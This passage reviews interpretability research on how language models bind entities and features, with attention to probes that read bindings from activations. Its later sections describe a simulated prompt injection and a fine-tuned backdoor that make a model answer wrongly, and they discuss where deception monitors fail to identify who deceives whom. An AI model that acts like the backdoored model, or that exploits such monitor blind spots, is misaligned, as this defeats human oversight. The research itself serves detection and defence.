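Gong concludes that models fail mainly at using items, not at locating them. The attention results for missed matches support this well. The 0.60 gain in $d'$ is weaker evidence because the intervention requires knowing which letter is the target. It also blurs every other letter, including the lure, which makes the task easier whatever caused the errors. A version of Xiong and colleagues' method, which doesn't use the target's location, changed $d'$ by only 0.11.

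### How far these limits apply to current models

The capacity figures of 3 and 16 pairs come from open models with at most 12 billion weights and don't apply to larger ones. At the easiest level of the updating task, the models in Chattaraj and Raj's study had to pick out 46 current values from 138 pairs and averaged 94 percent.

Recent models show few limits on tests designed to find the limits of human memory. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gave models ten such tasks, and all the models had near-perfect memory unless the researchers added a separate memory module to restrict them. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026), large models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro were too accurate to imitate human forgetting and almost never accepted false statements about what they had read. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working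 Memory in LLMs*, however, raises the possibility that models have strong limits when they must manipulate items and not just retain them, because the items can interfere with one another.

Language models still had difficulty in early 2026 with very long texts containing many similar items. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), one of the hardest retrieval tests has eight similar targets in a text of up to a million tokens. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on texts of half a million tokens or more. These figures date from March 2026, and newer models may well do better. The large differences between models of the same generation suggest that these failures are not a fixed property of transformers.

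### Why vision-language models confuse coloured shapes

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, make the more classic binding error of combining features from different objects. For example, given an image of a blue square and a red circle, a model may describe a blue circle. These errors resemble the illusory conjunctions that people report after a brief glance, and they become more common when objects share features.

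Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B binds the features of objects in a picture. The model saw a grid of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, such as "This is an image with a red square and a". It had to complete the caption with the missing object. The researchers found that the model uses each object's place in the image as its index:

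1. In layers 5 to 15, the words of the caption pick up the positions of the objects they describe.
2. In layers 18 to 21, a group of attention heads works out the position of the object that the caption hasn't mentioned.
3. In layers 21 to 27, other heads use this position to attend to the right part of the image and fetch the colour and shape.

To test the last step, they asked the model for the colour of a shape in a two-by-two grid and swapped the position indices of two objects. They made the swap as in a mean intervention, by adding an average difference vector, here to the keys at the image patches. When they swapped the indices in the layers that fetch the features, the model gave the other object's colour 93 to 99 percent of the time. An index based on place in the image has the same function as a binding ID in text, because it doesn't depend on what the object is.

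They then compared images whose objects have varied features with images whose objects share features. In a three-by-three grid, for example, the varied version has nine colours and nine shapes, while the shared version has every combination of three colours and three shapes. The position indices were weaker when objects shared features. The researchers tried to repair them by replacing the last token's vector in layer 18 with an average vector from varied images in which the missing object was in the same place.

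| Grid | Varied features | Shared features | Shared features, index replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. This supports a link between weak indices and wrong answers, but the replacement also gives the model the position of the missing object, which should improve accuracy somewhat whatever caused the errors. The rest of the gap remains either because the average vector is an imperfect index or because shared features also disrupt the step that fetches the colour and shape.

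Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the indices. A natural guess is that the problem starts in the first step, where the model has to match both features to find the position of "red square". When objects share features, other red things and other squares each match one of the two.

### Compositional codes and partial matches

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, May 2026) supports this guess. It distinguishes two ways to encode a green T. A compositional code combines a vector for green with a vector for T, so a green T is partly similar to a green L. A conjunctive code has an unrelated vector for every combination, so a green T is no more similar to a green L than to a red H.

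Researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape and measured how similar the model's vectors were for each pair of combinations. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from a compositional code and at 0.63 with that expected from a conjunctive one. The compositional code was also the closer match for LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46).

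A purely compositional code would have a correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern if one shared feature counts as half a match and the comparison includes each combination's match with itself. The two ideal patterns are similar because both treat these self-matches as perfect. The figure of 0.63 is therefore not evidence of a partly conjunctive code.

A compositional code causes trouble when the model searches among the objects in an image. It doesn't cause errors by itself, because each object has its own patches. In one test, the image had 50 letters: a target such as a green T, about 33 letters that shared its colour or its shape, and about 16 that shared neither. If an attention head gave the target a score of 4, each letter with one matching feature 2, and every other letter 0, the softmax would give the target only 17 percent of the attention and the partial matches together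 78 percent.

The model's attention did go mainly to the letters that shared a feature with the target. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that this interference causes the binding errors. Their evidence for this causal claim is correlational, since they didn't remove the attention to these letters and check whether the errors disappeared.

### Pointing at one object at a time

People can avoid illusory conjunctions by attending to objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested a similar remedy, in which a model writes each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, and answers only at the end. They first studied Molmo-7B, which its developers had trained to point at objects by writing coordinates. Its attention moved from object to object in step with the coordinates, although nobody had trained the attention directly. When the researchers replaced the attention for one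 object with that for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates.

They then trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point before answering and another to answer at once. On images with a single target, both versions could nearly always tell whether it was present. On images with more targets, which should be easier, only the pointing version remained accurate. For a counting task, they trained both versions on images with at most ten objects. The pointing version could also count 11 to 15 objects, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero for larger counts.

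The search result is better evidence about binding than the counting result, because the search target was a combination of colour and shape that had never been the target in training. Counting objects does not require knowing which colour goes with which shape, and a model that has never had to answer "eleven" may fail for that reason alone.

Extra computation doesn't explain the benefit of pointing, since versions that wrote dots in place of the coordinates did worse. Versions that described each object before locating it also did worse. Coordinates probably help because no two objects share them, so the model can use them to look up an object's features without matching on colour or shape. The method needs training examples with every object's coordinates, and even the pointing version made many counting errors on photographs. The tested models have only 7 to 12 billion weights, so the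 results don't show how often the largest current models confuse features.

### Do these errors have one cause?

In all of these tasks, the right item has to compete with similar ones when the model retrieves it. Suppose the target's attention score is higher than that of each of $m$ competitors by a margin $\Delta$. The softmax then gives the target a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1 + m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

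A longer list adds competitors, and it also reduces the margin if their order indices are close together. Each outdated value is a competitor that matches the key as well as the current value does. Objects that share a feature with the target have a smaller margin than objects that share none. So one formula could in principle describe all three kinds of error.

However, Gong's results show that it can't be the whole explanation. On most missed matches in the N-back task, attention was already on the target, and sharpening that attention had little effect. The model went wrong when it used the letter. With the confused shapes, the failure seems to come earlier, because attention goes to the wrong objects. General overlap between entity vectors doesn't explain the errors in long lists either, since it predicted almost nothing beyond what an item's position did.

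It is also unclear whether models lose information or fail to use it. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that a recall curve can't distinguish the two, because a model that keeps half of the pairs and retrieves them perfectly has the same recall as one that keeps them all and retrieves half. Gong's probes suggest that the model failed to use the information in the N-back task, since its activations contained the right answer even when it was misled by a lure. Nobody has shown the same for outdated values or for long lists of pairs.

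The errors also differ in type, which is another reason for caution. When a key is updated repeatedly, models confuse its values with each other but almost never with the values of other keys, whereas with coloured shapes they confuse features of different objects. Competition at retrieval could explain both, but so could two separate faults, one in tracking time and another in tracking place.

A direct test would be to provoke all three kinds of error in the same model and apply the same intervention to each. If weakening the content of competing items reduced all three, while random changes of the same size did not, that would be good evidence of a common cause.

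## Reading bindings out of a model's activations

When a model wrongly answers that Alice lives in Bangkok, it may have lost the correct binding between Alice and her city or failed to use it, or someone may have tampered with the model. Anyone who could decode the bindings from the model's activations could compare them with its answer and flag any disagreement.

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt developed propositional probes, which turn a model's activations into statements such as lives(Alice, France).

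### From activations to statements

The researchers worked with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gives the country, favourite food and occupation of two people, so the probe has to produce six statements. It does this in three steps:

1. Four "domain probes", for names, countries, foods and occupations, examine the vector at every token in layer 20. Each has a fixed list of words and one direction per word. It outputs the word whose direction has the highest dot product with the vector, or nothing if every dot product is below a threshold.
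2. For each country, food or occupation found, a similarity score measures how strongly the model binds it to each name.
3. The probe joins each attribute to the name with the highest score. The type of attribute determines the relation, so a country always produces a "lives in" statement.

The direction for "France" is the average vector for France minus the average over all countries. The similarity score is harder to construct, because it should depend only on the binding and not on the words. To find the directions that matter for binding, the researchers used texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." They first moved the labels of the two pairs to their midpoint, which removes the difference between them. Then they considered small vectors $x$, added at the names, and $y$, added at the countries. Let $F(x, y)$ be the average probability of the right country. Changing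 the names alone should have little effect, because the countries have no distinct labels to match. What matters is the joint effect of the two changes,

$$F(x, y) \approx F(0, 0) + x^{\top} H y, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\, \partial y_j}$$

$H$ is part of the Hessian of $F$, the table of its second derivatives. Singular value decomposition splits it into $U S V^{\top}$ and ranks directions by the size of their joint effect. The top 50 directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace. The similarity of tokens $s$ and $t$ is then

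$$d(s, t) = z_s^{\top}\, U S^2 U^{\top} z_t$$

where $z$ is a token's vector in layer 15 and $U$ and $S$ contain only the top directions.

In an example with invented numbers, we keep two directions, with strengths 2 and 1 in $S$. The coordinates along them are (1, 0) for Alice, (−1, 1) for Bob, (1, 1) for France and (−1, 1) for Thailand. Squaring the strengths gives weights of 4 and 1, so France scores 4 with Alice and −3 with Bob, while Thailand scores −4 with Alice and 5 with Bob. The probe therefore outputs lives(Alice, France) and lives(Bob, Thailand).

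The model also uses this subspace. In texts about three people, swapping only the part of two names' activations that lies in it made the model swap their countries. This worked even for the third person, although $H$ came from texts about only two people. But the similarity score didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, so the probes may be too noisy for texts with more than two people.

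### Accuracy on simple and rewritten texts

The researchers built the probes from texts that followed a fixed template. For harder tests, they had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite such texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They compared the probes with the model's own answers to questions about each person.

The table gives two measures. Exact match is the share of texts for which the output contains all six correct statements and no others. The Jaccard index is the number of statements in both the output and the correct set, divided by the number in either. An output with five correct statements and one wrong one scores 5/7, or 0.71.

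| Texts | Exact match, probes | Exact match, answers | Jaccard, probes | Jaccard, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Stories, with the same instruction | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, with the same instruction | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
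| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Much of the drop on stories probably comes from errors in recognising words rather than in binding them. The domain probes found exactly the right names in 99 percent of stories, the right countries in 92 percent, the right occupations in 88 percent and the right foods in 85 percent. If these errors were independent, all four would be right in 68 percent of stories, not far above the 55 percent that the whole method achieved. The binding subspace is still essential. Replacing it with a random subspace lowered the Jaccard index on template texts from 0.99 to 0.33, the score that results when three of the six attributes are assigned to the wrong person.

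The fixed lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations are a serious limitation. They include France but not Thailand, Alice or Bob, so these probes couldn't read the example above. The researchers also used some of the stories and translations to set the thresholds, so the harder texts were not completely new to the method.

Unusual word order causes another kind of error. If a text introduces Alice and Bob together, then gives the country of "the latter" before that of "the former", the countries appear in the opposite order from the names. The probes got both pairs right in 44 percent of such texts. Choosing each person's country independently at random would get both right 25 percent of the time, and pairing by order would always fail, so the subspace seems to contain both the order and the real binding. In most of the errors, the probes assigned both countries to one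 person. Requiring a different country for each person raised the score to 76 percent.

### When the answer contradicts the text

The lower rows of the table cover two situations in which the model's answers are unreliable. In the first, the sentence "Always answer the opposite" comes before the text. This imitates a prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as an attacker might do to plant a backdoor. The probes' output matched the text much more closely than the model's answers did, although the fine-tuning lowered the probes' exact match from 0.26 to 0.09.

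Feng, Russell and Steinhardt conclude that models often represent a text faithfully and then answer unfaithfully. The results support this for these two attacks, but the backdoor is a fairly easy case. The probes read the tokens of the text, which come before the question, so a model can answer wrongly by changing only what it does after those tokens. An attack that made the model store the wrong pairs while reading the text would be a harder test.

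Gender stereotypes are a third case, in which the binding itself may be wrong. The researchers used texts that place, for example, a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then describe the resident of Singapore as male and the resident of Canada as female. To find the CEO's gender, the model has to identify the CEO as the resident of Canada. Half of the texts described the two residents in the opposite order, so the model could not reliably match occupations to genders by order alone.

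*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* repeated this test with the same model and 400 texts. Its method predicts from the vector at "female" whether the word belongs to the first or the second person, which guessing would get right half the time. The prediction uses the entity index from the grid of entities and relations.

| Method | Text fits the stereotype | Text contradicts the stereotype |
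|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similarity in the binding subspace | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Cell indices | 0.95 | 0.94 |

So when the model calls the CEO male, its activations usually still contain the right pairing. The drop from 0.93 to 0.83 had suggested that stereotypes also distort the binding. Cell indices show almost no drop, so the earlier method may have caused part of the apparent distortion. The comparison isn't quite even, because the cell method learned from labelled examples with other words, whereas the binding subspace came from simple sentences about where people live. The figures in the first two rows are also estimates from a bar chart in the earlier paper.

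### Wrong answers with a readable binding

In all of these tests, something pushed the model towards a wrong answer. *Legible Failures* measures how often the right binding is readable when a model makes a mistake without such a push. The researchers gave 16 models lists of eight entities, each with one obligation. They trained a linear probe on the vector at the end of the question to predict the right obligation, then tested it on new lists.

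Two models made too few mistakes for a reliable estimate. In the other 14, the probe found the right obligation in an average of 32 percent of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among the eight. The figure ranged from 8 percent in Pythia-410M to 65 percent in OPT-1.3B and tended to be higher in models that did better on the task. So some mistakes are what the researchers call legible failures, where the model has the information but gives another answer. In most mistakes, though, the probe was wrong too.

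The probe might have learned to pick out the most recent obligation, or one that stood out for some other reason. To check, the researchers kept each list the same and asked about all eight entities in turn. A probe that ignored the question would be right one time in eight. This one was right about half the time, so its output depended on which entity the question named.

There was little sign of legible failures when a later instruction changed the binding or when the binding applied only within part of the text. In these cases, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1.4B's wrong answers was close to chance. This fits the evidence that models don't keep an up-to-date record of what each box contains.

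### Detecting errors

A probe that is right when the model is wrong could serve as an alarm. *Legible Failures* scores each answer by

$$c = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the probe and the model agree} \\ -p & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the probe's confidence. A confident probe that contradicts the model gives a very low score, which suggests an error.

The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, so the benefit comes from comparing the two answers.

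However, predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, did about as well. The probe's advantage was 0.025, with a confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.078. Entropy requires only the model's output probabilities, so this experiment gives little reason to use a probe just to detect errors. Unlike entropy, though, the probe can also suggest what the right answer might be.

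### Repairing the answer

To use that suggestion, the researchers changed the model's activations whenever the probe disagreed with the answer. Let $\mu_{\hat{c}}$ be the average vector for the obligation that the probe chose and $\mu_e$ the average for the one that the model gave. The new vector at the end of the question is

$$h^* = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e \rVert}$$

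with $\alpha = 0.5$. The method doesn't use the right answer at this stage, although the probe needed right answers for its training. The test had six pairs and 256 tokens of filler.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept | Repaired if given the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
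| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points, while random changes of the same size repaired only 2 to 18 percent of the errors. The last column shows two reasons the edit can fail. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit nearly always works when it has the right target, so the failures come mainly from the probe. In DeepSeek-Coder, the edit rarely changes the answer even with the right target, so the chosen layer must have little control over the answer.

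It is less clear that the edit repairs a binding. It moves the vector towards the average for a particular obligation, which may only make the model more likely to output the word for that obligation. A mean intervention on the label would be a more direct test, because it would not push the model towards a particular word.

The repair also depends on tuning. In another test with a fixed layer and strength, it corrected at most 19 percent of the errors in four small models from outside the Pythia family. Writing the decoded pair into the prompt before the question is simpler, and it raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average in six models.

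### Readable information that doesn't correct errors

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about repair in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave models 400 descriptions of medical cases, 144 of them hazardous, and checked whether the models recommended urgent action. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 45 percent of the hazards, while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

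They then tried four ways of using internal information to correct the missed hazards, three in Qwen and one in Steerling-8B, a model built around medical concepts. The best method moved Qwen's activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. It corrected 19 of 79 misses but undid 4 of 65 correct detections. Changing the features that a sparse autoencoder had linked to hazards had no effect. In Steerling-8B, changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones.

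Basu and colleagues overstate the gap between what the model encodes and what it does. They get 53 points by subtracting a detection rate of 45 percent from an AUROC of 0.982, but these are different measures, so the difference means little. The automatic scoring also missed many suitable recommendations, and a better version raised the measured detection rate to 73 percent.

The probe may also have had an easier task. One doctor wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while the other half were mostly harmless messages from real patients. A probe that only distinguished these two sources would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

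Still, the failed corrections are a good reason not to assume that readable information is usable. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) notes that researchers usually report detection and correction separately, often for different models. The more successful repair in *Legible Failures* had a separate target for each question and only six possible answers, while Basu and colleagues used general directions for "hazard" and let the model write freely. Nobody has tried either method on the other task, so the disagreement could come from the methods or from the tasks. Basu and colleagues suggest using probes to flag doubtful cases for a person to review, which would not require the model to correct itself.

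### Monitors that need to know who did what

Bindings matter for monitoring because a plan by the model to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a plan by the user to deceive the model. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor could tell such cases apart with the J-lens, which expresses part of a model's activations as a list of words. The test sentences described, for example, a doctor treating a nurse or a nurse treating a doctor.

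In three models with 12 to 27 billion weights, a linear probe on the full vector at the end of the sentence identified who did what 98 to 99 percent of the time. Accuracy was only 57 to 59 percent on the part of the vector that the J-lens reads, no better than on a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. A monitor that reads only this part might therefore detect deception without identifying who is deceiving whom.

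That part matters for binding in at least one model. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, erasing its ten most active directions at the entity's token lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99 to 74 percent, while the model could still answer other questions about the same people. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to binding.

The high accuracy on the full vector applies only to pairs of words that the probe had seen in training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, and tested it on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28 percent, well below chance. They attribute this result to the design of the test. At the entity's own token, the probe transferred to new pairs, but with only 59 to 64 percent accuracy. A monitor for ordinary text would constantly have to handle new names and pairings, so it would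 need a probe that transfers much better.
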